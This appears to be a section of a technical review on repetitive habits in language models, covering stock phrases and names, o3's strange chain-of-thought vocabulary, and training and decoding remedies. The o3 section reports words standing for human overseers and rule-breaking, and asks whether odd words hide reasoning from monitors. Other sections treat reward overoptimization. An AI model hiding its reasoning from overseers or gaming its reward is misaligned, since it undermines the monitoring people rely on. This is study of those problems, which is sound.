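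A test on reward models came closer to isolating the effect of "rather than". Four models scored 424 sentences from real papers as written, without the "rather than" clause, and with a different clause of the same length in its place. All four tended to score the original higher than either alternative, and they scored it above the same-length replacement in 67–71% of cases. Length alone therefore doesn't explain the preference, but the content of the clause might, since each sentence had only one replacement. For three of the four models, the clause raised the score more when one annotator had found it annoying.

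These results support the claim that rewards favour "rather than". Training apparently did not make the phrase more common in the Tülu models, one of the few cases where this can be checked. The preference data for Tülu favoured the phrase slightly, but its rate was no higher after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning. For papers based on 2026 abstracts, the rate fell from 0.44 to 0.21. Only a handful of papers at each stage contained the phrase, so a modest increase could have gone unnoticed, but an increase to the level of GPT-6-sol could not.

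The habit in commercial models must therefore depend on something that Tülu's training lacked. Zamaraeva and colleagues suspect the cause is preference training that rewards the appearance of caution. Saying what a claim does not mean can look careful in a single response, and raters who compare single responses never see the phrase repeated throughout a long paper. An experiment with the UltraFeedback dataset gives this idea modest support. Models had received randomly chosen instructions, and an instruction to be honest raised the odds of "rather than" by 15% compared with an instruction to be helpful. Training for honesty might not have the same effect as prompting for it.

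The models also revised their papers in response to a critical review. In its revisions, GPT-6-sol used "rather than" slightly less, from 1.98 to 1.84 per 1,000 words, but its use of "X, not Y" rose from 1.23 to 1.77. Self-conditioning could have contributed to this increase, since the first draft was in the context. The review could equally have caused it by prompting more qualifications, and the experiment did not include revisions made without a review for comparison.

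### Elias, Elara and the lighthouse

Character names give a cleaner measure of repetition than ordinary vocabulary, because a story request seldom requires a particular name. Researchers count how many separate stories use the same name, since a name has to recur within a story for the story to make sense.

In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from small models by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI. The prompts asked for a story and gave no other details. At least one of eleven words, including three names, appeared in 88.3% of the stories. "Elias" appeared in 26.5% of them and "lighthouse" in 51.2%.

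The Allen Institute's model belongs to the OLMo 3 family, whose training data are public, so Hamilton and Mimno could look for the source. The table gives occurrences per million words.

| Text | "Elias" | "Elara" | "Lighthouse" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published novels, 2007–2021 | 2.7 | 0.0 | 5.5 |
| Fiction in OLMo 3's pre-training data | 4.0 | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| Fiction in OLMo 3's later training data | 52.7 | 108 | 10.1 |
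| Stories by the four models | 2,428 | 1,221 | 3,005 |

Of the 78,958 stories in the later training data, 3,053 (about 4%) included at least one of the eleven words. These stories are a likely source of the names, which hardly appear in the pre-training data. But because they are such a small share, simple imitation can't explain why the words dominate the output.

The share of stories with these words was 3.0% in the supervised fine-tuning data, 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. These figures do not show whether preference training favours the words, because Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred response in each pair. If the rejected responses mention Elias just as often, the pairs give no signal in favour of the name. The rejected responses are public, so anyone could make this comparison.

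The prompts may also explain part of the difference between 4% and 88.3%. Many of the training stories are fan fiction about existing characters, where a new lighthouse keeper would be out of place. A fairer comparison would use only training stories whose prompts left the names and setting open. Hamilton and Mimno suggest that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, which would leave the lighthouse stories as a safe alternative. They did not test this by retraining a model without those stories.

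Self-conditioning probably links some of the eleven words. Claude gave 56% of its stories the title "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret", and once that title is in the context, the story will almost certainly include a lighthouse and a keeper. The count of recurring words therefore overstates the number of separate habits. Self-conditioning doesn't explain why the model generates that title.

*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) analysed 44,782 stories by 20 models. Without any countermeasures, two characters picked at random from the same model's stories shared a name 7.3% of the time. When the researchers banned the known favourites, the models began to overuse other names, so the repetition may come from a lack of variety rather than a preference for particular names.

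New favourites appeared after "Elias" was banned, but the ban should have restored most of the variety if a reward had simply favoured that name. The result fits better with a general concentration of probability on a few likely choices, which typicality bias could produce, or with a reward that favoured many names of the same kind.

In their work on OLMo 3, Hamilton and Mimno found where the words in the lighthouse pattern occur in the training data, but not why they became dominant. Mozo Quesada and colleagues overstate this result when they describe it as an end-to-end attribution of the pattern to its source documents.

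Recurring names may also return to the training data through published text. *The Ghost Couple* (2026) lists web pages that feature two other stock characters, Marcus Chen and Elena Vasquez. They appear as a protagonist and a mentor in one ebook, and as the heroes of a series whose supposed author has 88 books on Amazon. If developers collect such books for pre-training, the names could spread between different companies' models without any shared reward. The list shows that the names have reached the web, but not that any model has learned them from it.

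### Reports on newer models

Wu and colleagues reviewed what eight developers had published up to 1 October 2026 and found few measurements for the newest models comparable to those in OpenAI's goblin investigation. An OpenAI note on GPT-6 Sol and Luna covers stock terminology and awkward phrasing, but it gives selected before-and-after examples and no overall rate. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5.5 puts its main point earlier, after users complained about jargon and unclear phrasing.

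Anthropic reports a score for sycophancy, which it defines to include unprompted excessive praise. In about 4,000 automated tests per model, Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with 1.77 for Opus 5. The score combines praise with agreement and apology, so it doesn't measure how often a model uses any particular phrase.

Xiaomi's report on MiMo-V2.6-Pro is more specific about repetition, but Xiaomi measured repeated actions, not catchphrases. It counted cases where a single response called the same software tool more than once with identical inputs. The replacement model was meant to reduce these repeated calls.

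The most direct figure for wording in a recent model comes from an industry study done outside the AI laboratories by Druck and colleagues, and cited by Zamaraeva and colleagues. It compared 10,000 web articles written before ChatGPT with 90,000 generated on matching topics by nine recent models. GPT-6 Astra used corrective phrases, such as "not just" and "rather than", at about 12 times the human rate. Matching the topics makes the comparison of frequency fair, but the study didn't examine the model's rewards or an earlier stage of its training.

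## Repeated words in the reasoning of OpenAI's o3

OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model released in 2025, usually answers in normal English, but its chain of thought often uses words such as "disclaim", "overshadow", "vantage", "illusions" and "marinade" where they make little sense, sometimes in long runs. The reward used to train reasoning models usually depends on the answer and not the wording of the reasoning, so it isn't obvious why such words would become common.

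### What the reasoning looks like

OpenAI shows users only summaries of o3's reasoning. Most public examples of the full text come from a 2025 study by Schoen and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) quotes a passage that contains "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade" and then repeats several similar words more than ten times.

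In another transcript, o3 goes over the same question repeatedly, then starts repeating "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim". Statement loops in LoopBench began similarly, with ideas repeating before words did. But o3 writes "Ok I'm going insane", gets out of the loop and finishes the task.

Schoen and colleagues compared word frequencies in o3's reasoning with those in general web text. According to 1a3orn, "marinade" was 8,344 times as frequent when o3 worked on science questions and 6,943 times as frequent in tests of its alignment. A comment on 1a3orn's *The unintelligibility is ours* (2026) gives a ratio of up to 60,000 for "overshadow".

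Such large ratios are possible only for words that are rare in web text. If a word makes up one in a million words of web text, a ratio of 8,344 makes it about one in 120. The ratios don't show whether a word is spread over many transcripts or concentrated in a few long runs. 1a3orn at first suspected that the published examples were extremely selective, but after seeing these figures accepted that the words are very common.

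Some of the unusual words have a meaning. The Decoder's news report *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought...* notes that "watchers" often stood for human overseers, while "fudge" and "cunning" were associated with breaking rules. The meanings of "illusions" and "overshadow" varied from one passage to another.

### Four explanations

*By-products of credit assignment.* 1a3orn calls these repeated words spandrels, a term from evolutionary biology for traits that arise as side effects of other traits. A word that the model happened to repeat after a good step gets the same advantage as the rest of the successful rollout, like the aside in the earlier mathematics example.

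This process could also make runs of a repeated word longer. Suppose a successful rollout contains fifty copies of "illusions" in a row. Forty-nine of them follow another copy, so the update mostly raises the probability that one copy follows another. The effect shrinks as that probability approaches 1, and failed rollouts with similar runs have the opposite effect. Nobody has measured the net effect in o3.

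The repeated words may have acquired compact, non-standard meanings that help the model reason. In a comment on 1a3orn's post, Jozdien, a researcher who has studied illegible reasoning, suggests the weaker hypothesis that the words may have started as accidents and become slightly useful, perhaps because each extra token gives the network another round of computation.

*Clearing the context.* Filler pushes a line of reasoning that isn't working further back in the context, which may make the model more likely to try a new approach. This is plausible because the models that Duan and colleagues examined gave much of their attention to the most recent tokens. But repeated filler also becomes recent text, and could trap the model in a new loop.

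If the reward doesn't favour ordinary English, the model's use of words may drift without becoming more efficient, as the language of an isolated community does.

These explanations imply different results if researchers delete the words from a chain of thought and let the model continue. The table's predictions for deletion mostly follow 1a3orn and Jozdien, and those for drift and replacement extend their reasoning.

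| Explanation | Deleting the words | Replacing them with other filler |
|---|---|---|
| By-product | Little or no loss of accuracy | Little or no loss |
| Useful tokens | Large loss if they carry compact meanings, small loss in Jozdien's version | Large loss if they carry meanings, perhaps none if any extra token would do |
| Clearing the context | Some loss | Little or no loss |
| Drift | Loss where the words carry meaning | The same loss, but a plain English translation should restore accuracy |

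A small loss after deletion would be hard to interpret. As Jozdien points out, a model trained with these words may do slightly worse without them simply because it isn't used to their absence. Deleting equally common but harmless words from the same passages would give a baseline.

1a3orn also considers whether the model uses odd words to hide its reasoning from people. If so, these words should be more common in alignment tests, where the model would have more reason to hide something, but "marinade" was more common on science questions. Another possibility is that separately learned habits conflict on unusual problems. In that case, odd language should appear mostly on those problems and should not increase much over training.

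Outside researchers can't run the deletion test on o3 because they can't edit its reasoning. OpenAI's interface also doesn't let them lower the probability of specific words in its reasoning models. They can't substitute gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, because Schoen and colleagues did not find the vocabulary in it.

### Putting the words in a prompt

In an informal test, one user asked o3 to create a sudoku puzzle and scattered words that o3 often repeats, such as "disclaim", "marinade" and "overshadow", through the request. The visible reasoning did not mention them. When the user replaced them with random words such as "glitch" and "buffer", the reasoning described the wording as strange and treated it as a stylistic choice. The user proposed that the repeated words act as padding that shifts the network's internal state without conveying meaning.

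The result may not be reliable. Another user tried the same random words and got only a passing remark about a "glitchy feel". Near-synonyms of the odd words, such as "renounce" and "obscure", also got only one brief, confused mention. "Glitch" may be an easier theme for a puzzle than "disclaim", and models learn to ignore stray text because web pages are full of it. Both users saw only summaries, so the full reasoning may have included words that the summaries left out.

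The first user later found evidence against the padding idea. In one set of published transcripts, 100 of the 114 uses of "marinade" came at the end of the phrase "they parted disclaim marinade". Words used only as padding would not need a fixed order. Self-conditioning could explain the order even if the phrase has no meaning, because each word may make the next one likely.

The blogger nostalgebraist asked o3 what a string of eight such words meant. After looking for ciphers and hidden initials, o3 wrote the same 14-word phrase 14 times, stopped, and later fell into similar loops. This looks like self-reinforcement, since the loop repeated words already in the context. A control prompt with eight ordinary words would show whether o3's own vocabulary is especially likely to cause loops.

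### Gibberish in successful attempts

The best direct support for the by-product explanation comes from *CWM* (2025), Meta's report on a different model, built for writing code. Meta trained it with a variant of GRPO on programming, software engineering and mathematics. Gibberish usually lowered the reward and became rarer at first. It could increase later, especially on long software engineering tasks, when some attempts containing gibberish succeeded and training reinforced them.

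This can happen even if gibberish usually accompanies failure. Suppose the model makes eight equally long attempts at a task and only one succeeds. With rewards of 1 for success and −1 for failure, the average is −0.75. Meta's method subtracts this average, so the successful attempt gets an advantage of +1.75 and each failure gets −0.25. If the success and three of the failures contain gibberish, the advantages of those four attempts add up to 1.75 − 0.75 = +1, even though three of them failed. If the success had contained no gibberish, the total for the attempts with gibberish would have been negative, so a lasting increase in gibberish requires either luck or some link between gibberish and success.

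The rewards in *CWM* came from software checks, such as hidden tests of the finished code. Gibberish could therefore spread without a learned reward model that gave it high scores. Training also had no KL penalty, so it did not directly penalize unusual wording.

Meta stopped the increase by rejecting any attempt with a token that was both rare in general and very improbable in its context. The probability threshold was about one in 950,000, roughly a seventh of the chance of picking a given token at random from the vocabulary. This filter worked better than filters based only on probability and position.

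However, it might not catch o3's long runs of repeated words. Repeated text quickly becomes probable, so after the first few copies of "illusions" the next one may be very likely. Meta's gibberish consisted of improbable tokens, which suggests a different kind of failure, even if credit assignment contributed to both.

Meta's result is also weak evidence against the idea that gibberish clears the context. 1a3orn predicts fewer strange tokens in models that can use tools, because a tool call is another way to interrupt stale reasoning. In Meta's training, the problem was worst on software engineering tasks, where the model had tools.

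### A dispute over measurement

Jozdien's 2025 paper on illegible reasoning suggested that the problem extended well beyond OpenAI. In one experiment, DeepSeek's R1 answered 100 difficult science questions three times each, and GPT-4o graded how hard the reasoning was to read. The average illegibility score was 4.30, and many responses contained strings of unrelated words.

nostalgebraist (2026), in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, suspected a fault in the computer setup used to run R1. Outside companies host the model, and a badly configured copy can produce random-looking text both in its reasoning and in its answers. nostalgebraist reran Jozdien's code with a different hosting company. The average score fell to 2.28, and no response scored above 5.

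The new host's version also made fewer errors, with 28.8% of its answers wrong compared with 40.3% in the original data. On questions where the original reasoning had an average illegibility score of 7 or more, the error rate fell from 78% to 48%. If the gibberish had been a sign of better reasoning, the more readable version should have done worse.

Jozdien found the rerun convincing and agreed that faulty hosting had contaminated the results, leaving some of the paper's claims without good evidence. But Jozdien pointed out that illegible reasoning might help a model somewhat, even if readable reasoning would help more. Comparing two hosts can't show whether it does, because the faulty setup may have damaged both the wording of the reasoning and the accuracy of the answers.

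The grader also made errors, sometimes giving high illegibility scores to reasoning that was readable but hard to follow. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* also describes problems with using language models to judge legibility and with reproducing OpenAI's pattern in open models. The rerun therefore removes much of the evidence that R1 shares o3's problem, but it doesn't explain why o3 has it.

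### Does training make reasoning unreadable by default?

In 2026, a dispute developed over how far o3's language is a normal result of outcome-based training, which rewards a model for getting the right result. Bronson Schoen, the 2025 study's first author, attributes the changes in meaning to outcome-based training and most of the long repetitions to the safety training that followed it.

A March 2026 OpenAI post by Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya supports the claim about meaning. They examined versions of o3 from different stages of its capabilities training, before any safety training. Early on, the model rarely used "watchers", "scoreboard" or "aggregator". Later it used these words more often, and increasingly to refer to whatever might be monitoring or scoring it.

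Finding these changes took extensive manual reading. Comparing word counts with web text can identify extreme outliers such as "disclaim", but it doesn't show whether a familiar word has taken on a new meaning. The post gives good evidence that usage changed during training, but without a comparison run it can't show which part of training caused the change.

In comments on *The unintelligibility is ours*, Schoen writes that o3 had far fewer runs of repeated words, such as "disclaim disclaim illusions", before safety training, although its language was already unusual. Safety training included supervised fine-tuning on examples of reasoning. Schoen had originally blamed capabilities training for the repetitions and found the result surprising.

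The public evidence for this comparison is a small number of transcripts, without rates for the two versions, so it doesn't show whether safety training made runs of repeated words start more often or last longer. If each copy of a word has a 50% chance of leading to another, runs average two copies. At 90%, they average ten, even if they start no more often. Measuring separately how often runs start and how often they continue would show how much of the change came from stronger self-reinforcement.

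Nobody has established why safety training would have this effect. The model may have learned some of the odd words by imitating example reasoning that already contained them, much as later OpenAI models may have learned to mention goblins.

nostalgebraist and 1a3orn reply that if outcome-based training normally led to such language, other companies' models should have it too. nostalgebraist finds the reasoning of models from Google, xAI, DeepSeek, Moonshot and several other developers much more readable than o3's, including models that are more capable than o3. In their view, the cause lies in particular training choices, such as the text a model learns from before reinforcement learning begins. 1a3orn expects companies to drop o3's style because it wastes tokens.

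Excerpts of reasoning from the later models GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also contain words such as "marinade" and "illusions", but these may not be separate evidence. 1a3orn suspects that OpenAI trained these models partly on o3's reasoning, in which case they could have learned these words from it.

1a3orn also argues that other models' shorthand is mostly an imitation of human notes. DeepSeek V3.2 sometimes shortens "Dog" to "Dg", which takes two tokens instead of one. In one passage, restoring the full words reduced the length from 92 tokens to 89. Another model's reasoning contained a Chinese phrase with a common typing error, in which one character replaces another with the same pronunciation. Models don't type, so it probably learned the error from text that people typed. These examples are evidence against the idea that models are developing an efficient new language, but a model that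 starts from human shorthand could still drift away from it.

Schoen objects that readable reasoning may be the result of training. After seeing R1 mix languages in its reasoning, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language and reported that performance fell slightly. Other developers rarely say how they train reasoning text. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Anthropic accidentally let graders see the chain of thought while training several recent models. Claude's readable reasoning is therefore weak evidence about what happens without training pressure on the reasoning.

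nostalgebraist answers that this makes Schoen's position hard to test. If odd reasoning supports it, and readable reasoning only suggests hidden pressure towards readability, no released model could count against it. This is a fair criticism of using released models as evidence, but it applies to the opposing view as well, because undisclosed training choices could explain almost any difference between companies.

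The most relevant public case is R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without first teaching it from examples of reasoning. Its reasoning mixed languages and could be hard to read, which supports Schoen's view that language can drift when nothing prevents it. But nostalgebraist remembers it as much more readable than o3's. Some drift seems to be a common result of outcome-based training, while o3's long repetitions probably depend on something more specific to OpenAI's training.

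### No known reward for the words

Nobody has shown that a learned reward model favours "disclaim", "overshadow" or any of the other odd words. The by-product explanation doesn't need one.

*OpenAI's myopia keeps causing alignment problems* (2026) attributes o3's strange reasoning to heavy optimization against its chain of thought. A commenter on the post disputes this, citing OpenAI's statements. In September 2024, OpenAI wrote that it could not train user preferences onto the chain of thought if it wanted to use that text to monitor its models. That December, it said it avoided direct optimization pressure on the chain of thought during reinforcement learning. Both statements are compatible with Schoen's account, because supervised fine-tuning on example reasoning can change the wording without a reward.

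A learned reward may have affected some newer models. Redwood Research reports that graders also had access to the chain of thought in some reinforcement learning for recent OpenAI models. The graders could therefore have favored certain words, but their access doesn't show that they did. Even a reward model that reads only the answer could reinforce odd words in the reasoning, as the counselling and story experiments suggest.

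OpenAI could investigate this by comparing rollouts, as it did for "goblin", and then having the grader score the same rollout with and without the words.

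## Trials of remedies in training and at generation

The remedies that can work for an overused word such as "marinade" depend on why the model overuses it. If the grader favours the word, developers can correct the reward or limit how far training optimises for it. If the model repeats the word because it has just written it, they can train the model to stop repeating itself or change how the software picks tokens. Most trials measure loops, so there is much less evidence about tics.

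### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models trained on the same preferences. If one model gives a defective response a high score, the others can pull the combined score down. The simplest method averages the scores. More cautious methods take the lowest score, or subtract a penalty from the average that grows as the scores diverge.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports trials that used a "gold" reward model in place of human judges. When an ensemble was used to pick the best of many responses, cautious ways of combining the models' scores showed no overoptimization, but plain averaging did when 25% of the labels were wrong. Under PPO, the cautious methods reduced overoptimization, and adding a small KL penalty eliminated it.

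Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion with human preference data. They pretrained five language models from different random seeds and made five reward models from each. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons but often disagreed about text from a policy trained on one of them. Models from different pretraining runs disagreed most, which made them the better ensemble. The summary that a single reward model scored highest among several beat the starting policy's summary 85.3% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble of five models with shared pretraining and 90% for five with separate pretraining. A larger reward model trained on the same data judged these comparisons, so it may share some of the smaller models' errors.

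Policies trained against the better ensembles still developed artifacts. About 8% of the assistant responses in the preference data were lists, compared with about half of the trained policy's responses. Summaries doubled in length, as did the longest passage copied from the source. When the reward measured factual consistency instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

An ensemble can correct an error only where its members disagree. Suppose five reward models all add 0.2 for a tic, and each also makes independent errors. Averaging shrinks the independent errors but leaves the 0.2. Taking the lowest score doesn't remove the bonus, because every score includes it. Subtracting a penalty for disagreement doesn't remove it either, because the models agree on it. With a β of 0.1, the self-reinforcing tic in the worked example would still reach 85% of sentences.

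The reward models are likely to share errors because they learn from the same labels and often start from the same pretrained model. Eisenstein and colleagues add that training can move a policy towards responses unlike any in the preference data, where the reward models may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove a general version of this. They treat the reward models as independent draws from one training process and average n of them. As n grows, the true quality of the optimal policy approaches that of a policy trained on the process's average reward, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Any bias in that average carries over to the policy, however many models are used. The theorem is little help in choosing a practical number of models, because the worst-case constant in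 its bound is about five billion when scores lie between −1 and 1 and β is 0.1.

The main drawback of an ensemble is the computation needed to train and run several models. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes a way to reduce this computation by giving one network three output layers that each produce a score. This network performed about as well as three separate reward models and needed one pass through the training data instead of three. But the three scores share almost the whole network, so this design doesn't make their errors more independent.

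### Corrections for length and style

When developers know which feature a reward model wrongly favours, they can subtract a penalty for it. In the worked example with a bonus for every tic, responses grew until they reached the length limit. A penalty of 0.046 per sentence would bring them back to roughly their original length, because it cancels the factor of 1.578 by which each extra sentence increased the total weight. But it subtracts the same amount from the reward of every twenty-sentence response, so their relative probabilities wouldn't change, and the tic would still appear in 76% of their sentences.

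A length correction therefore removes the reward for padding but not the reward for a stock phrase. Developers can also overcorrect for length, as some newer reward models show. The factual-consistency reward in the experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues already made summaries too short.

A hard limit is another way to control length. In *MiroMind-M1*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained models to solve mathematics problems and gave no reward to any response over a length limit, which they raised in stages. Their 32-billion-parameter model wrote much shorter answers than a comparable model, Skywork-OR1-32B-Preview, with little difference in accuracy. The two models also differed in training data and methods, so the limit may not explain the whole difference in length.

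Style corrections work the same way, but someone must first identify each style. During the counselling and story runs, a language model automated this step by writing the penalties.

Developers could also test a corrected reward before training on it. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show how to predict the effect of optimal training by sampling responses from the starting model and weighting each one by exp(r/β). They propose using this prediction to choose between reward models, with quality measured by a more trusted score. The same calculation works with any measure, so a developer could use the share of responses that contain "goblin". In their tests, estimates of the reward gain usually settled within a thousand responses per prompt, though small values of β required more. A phrase that the starting model almost never writes would also require more.

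### The KL penalty

A larger β reduces the effect of a reward error without correcting it. In the theory, only the ratio of the bonus to β matters, so doubling β has the same effect as halving the bonus. The table shows the effect of β on the tic, with a bonus of 0.2, and on a response that really is better than an alternative by 0.2.

| β | Sentences with the self-reinforcing tic | Increase in the better response's odds |
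|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 85% | 7.4 times |
| 0.2 | 8.3% | 2.7 times |
| 0.4 | 2.8% | 1.6 times |

Raising the KL penalty coefficient from 0.1 to 0.2 nearly eliminates the tic, because the bonus is then too small to sustain long runs. It also removes much of the real improvement, because the penalty depends only on how far the policy has moved, whether or not the change is useful.

Developers resolve this trade-off differently. Several experiments on learned rewards used a β of 0.1 or 0.02. Li and colleagues note that developers training models on mathematics often leave the penalty out to encourage long reasoning, at the risk that the policy drifts far from its starting point.

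Training also gains less reward than theory allows for a given KL divergence from the reference model. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested PPO, GRPO and DPO on a summarization task and a safety task, and all three fell well short of the highest reward possible at the same divergence. Picking the best of n responses came close, but needed almost 10,000 responses per prompt at the largest divergences.

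### Penalizing repeated text during training

*Unlikelihood training* teaches a model to make particular tokens less likely. The method comes from *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019), and *Implicit Unlikelihood Training* (2021) gives the extra loss at each position as

loss = − Σ log( 1 − p(c | context) )

The sum runs over a set of unwanted tokens c. In the simplest version, these are all the tokens already in the context except the correct next one. An unwanted token with a probability of 0.9 adds 2.3 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.1 adds 0.1. In another version, the model first writes a continuation, and the loss penalizes tokens that complete a phrase it has already used. This second version acts directly on self-reinforcement because the model learns from contexts that contain its own repetitions.

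*Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) trains a model using a reward. It repeatedly samples text from the model, sorts the samples into groups by reward and marks each group with its own token. The model learns to imitate all the groups, with a KL penalty, and then generates text after the token for the best group. For repetition, the reward came from counting repeated phrases of two to four words, with fewer repeats scoring higher, so there was no learned reward model to exploit.

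The tests of both methods used a small GPT-2 model with greedy decoding. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts human text, so lower is better. People gave the overall ratings, and higher is better.

| Training | Repeated two-word sequences | Perplexity | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 69% | 24.2 | 1.96 |
| Quark | 40% | 26.2 | 2.77 |
| Unlikelihood | 24% | 28.6 | 3.00 |
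| Both | 19% | 28.0 | 3.87 |

Both methods reduced repetition substantially but made the models somewhat worse at predicting human text. In a separate experiment on toxic language, Lu and colleagues varied β in Quark. Larger values made the text more fluent but slightly more toxic, which is the same trade-off as in the theory.

Li and colleagues added a repetition penalty to the reward for their mathematics models. If r is the reward for a correct answer and f is the share of the response that lies inside a detected loop, the advantage of rollout i is

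A_i = ( (r_i − f_i) − mean(r − f) ) / std(r − f)

Suppose two of four rollouts are right and two are wrong, and one of the wrong ones spends 80% of its length in a loop. Without f, each right rollout has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1, so looping is penalized no more than an ordinary mistake. With f, the advantages become about +0.93 for each right rollout, −0.40 for the wrong one that doesn't loop and −1.46 for the one that does. The penalty is largest for loops that start early, since these take up more of the response.

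Training a 7-billion-parameter model was more stable with the penalty than without it, judging by accuracy on two years of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. Li and colleagues don't report how often either version looped, so the penalty's effect on repetition is unknown. The penalty changes what the reward favours, but every token in a rollout, including the sound reasoning before the loop, still gets the same advantage. It also doesn't penalise tics, because f is zero unless the detector finds a loop.

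None of these penalties targets the shared offset behind the "textt" collapse.

### Repeated actions by agents

*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of spreading a penalty over a long task. The agents were language models that work by calling software tools step by step. A run counted as looping if the agent repeated a call with the same inputs and got the same result, even once. When the record of earlier steps exceeded 4,096 tokens, the agent replaced older steps with a summary.

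Their own method uses DPO. When an agent repeats a call, the repeated call becomes the rejected response. The preferred response is the next call in the same run that differs from it and isn't a repeat. Both responses share the context from just before the repetition. The method requires no human labels or reward model. For comparison, Chen and colleagues used GRPO, with either a penalty on each looping action or a single loop reward at the end of the run. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on 300 tasks from CodeGym, a collection of problems that take many tool calls.

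| Training | Runs with a loop | Tasks solved | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 25.1% | 15.0 |
| One loop reward per run | 47.3% | 25.3% | 13.5 |
| Penalty on each looping action | 15.0% | 24.7% | 6.4 |
| DeLoop | 6.1% | 25.9% | 4.7 |

The per-action penalty probably worked so much better than the single reward because of credit assignment. The penalty applies only to the looping actions, which are the ones the agent should change, whereas a reward at the end of a run applies to the useful calls as well as the repeated ones.

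An agent that takes fewer steps has fewer chances to repeat itself, but this doesn't explain all of DeLoop's effect, because looping actions also fell as a share of all steps, from 24.9% to 2.5%. A low loop rate can still be misleading. With a higher learning rate, only 0.7% of runs looped, but the agent stopped after an average of 1.6 steps and solved just 19.3% of tasks.

Choosing β required a similar balance. Of the values tested, 0.05 gave the lowest loop rate. At 0.2, the policy stayed closer to its starting point and looped in 36.7% of runs. At 0.01, it looped in 17.3% and solved only 16.3% of tasks.

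Imitation training on the preferred calls alone left 37.7% of runs looping. Adding an imitation term to DeLoop raised its loop rate from 6.1% to 27.0%, although a similar term can help prevent the collapse of ranking losses. Here the agent mainly needs to learn what to avoid. Plain DPO made the looping call much less likely. It also made the preferred call less likely, a side effect that causes trouble elsewhere, but the drop was too slight to do much harm.

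These loops differ from repeated text in that an earlier occurrence made another less likely, at least in one test. Chen and colleagues deleted the record of the agent's most recent call from 300 histories. The agent repeated that call in 48.8% of samples without the record and only 3.3% with it. Many loops under summarization therefore come from lost information, and DeLoop is only indirect evidence about self-reinforcement. But forgetting doesn't explain all of them, because in about a quarter of runs the agent repeated a call that was still in its context word for word.

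After training with DeLoop, the agent proposed an exact duplicate of an earlier call in 13.6% of tasks. Without that training, it did so in 71.3% of tasks even when software refused duplicates and returned the earlier result, about as often as without the block. Training hardly changed the model's general ability. It solved 52 of 182 programming problems afterward, compared with 53 before.

### When sampling cannot leave a loop

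Changing the sampling method requires no training. Most software discards unlikely tokens before sampling, often by nucleus (top-p) sampling. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (Chen and Wang, 2026) proves that this step can make a loop permanent. If the loop's next token has a probability of at least p, top-p sampling keeps only that token. That position is then locked, and a loop whose positions are all locked will continue until the length limit.

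Suppose a repeated sentence has ten tokens, each with a probability of 95%. Sampling from the full distribution repeats the whole sentence 60% of the time, so the loop usually ends after a few copies. Top-p sampling at 0.9 repeats it every time.

Chen and Wang repeated sentences and short structured texts up to 200 times in the contexts of eleven open models. With top-p at 0.9, 71–100% of the texts were locked throughout the last ten repetitions they measured, compared with none when sampling had no cutoff.

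A common remedy subtracts a penalty d from the logit of each token that has already appeared. If top-p sampling follows the penalty, a position is certain to stay locked when

log( q / (1 − q) ) − d ≥ log( p / (1 − p) )

A penalty with a fixed maximum therefore only raises the level that the model's probability of repeating must reach before the loop locks. For a top-p of 0.9, a penalty of 2 raises that level from 90% to 98.5%. The table shows an invented case in which the penalty applies only to the loop's next token, and the growing penalty is 0.5 for each copy so far.

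| Copies so far | Probability without a penalty | With a fixed penalty of 2 | With the growing penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 54.9% | 84.5% |
| 2 | 96% | 76.5% | 89.8% |
| 4 | 98% | 86.9% | 86.9% |
| 8 | 99% | 93.1% (locked) | 64.5% |
| 16 | 99.9% | 99.3% (locked) | 25.1% |

A fixed penalty on repeated tokens is at first stronger than one that grows with each earlier use of a token, but the model's tendency to repeat eventually outweighs it. In ten of the eleven models, a fixed penalty of 1 left 77–100% of texts stuck in a loop through the last ten repetitions. The growing penalty left none stuck.

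Ginart, Kodali and colleagues (2025) found in *Lempel-Ziv Penalty* that a penalty that grows for every token, including ordinary words, fails on long reasoning because common and necessary tokens eventually become almost unusable. In one example, the model repeated a token until the penalty became too large, then began repeating another.

Raising the temperature reduces looping but can also make a model produce fewer of the requested items. At a temperature of 0.6 without a cutoff, no position can lock, yet Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B still looped to the length limit in 53 and 40 of 360 attempts at structured text such as tables and lists. The chance of leaving a loop may be too small for a model to escape before the limit. At a temperature of 1, these numbers fell to 24 and 0, but Llama produced only 46.7% of the requested items, compared with 66.1% under its usual settings.

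Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.7 raised the share of runs that looped through repeated actions from 57.3% to 63.3%, and a token repetition penalty raised it to 65.7%. But agents solved somewhat more tasks with either setting. Penalizing individual tokens suits this problem poorly because an agent often has to reuse a tool's name with new inputs.

### Penalties on repeated sequences

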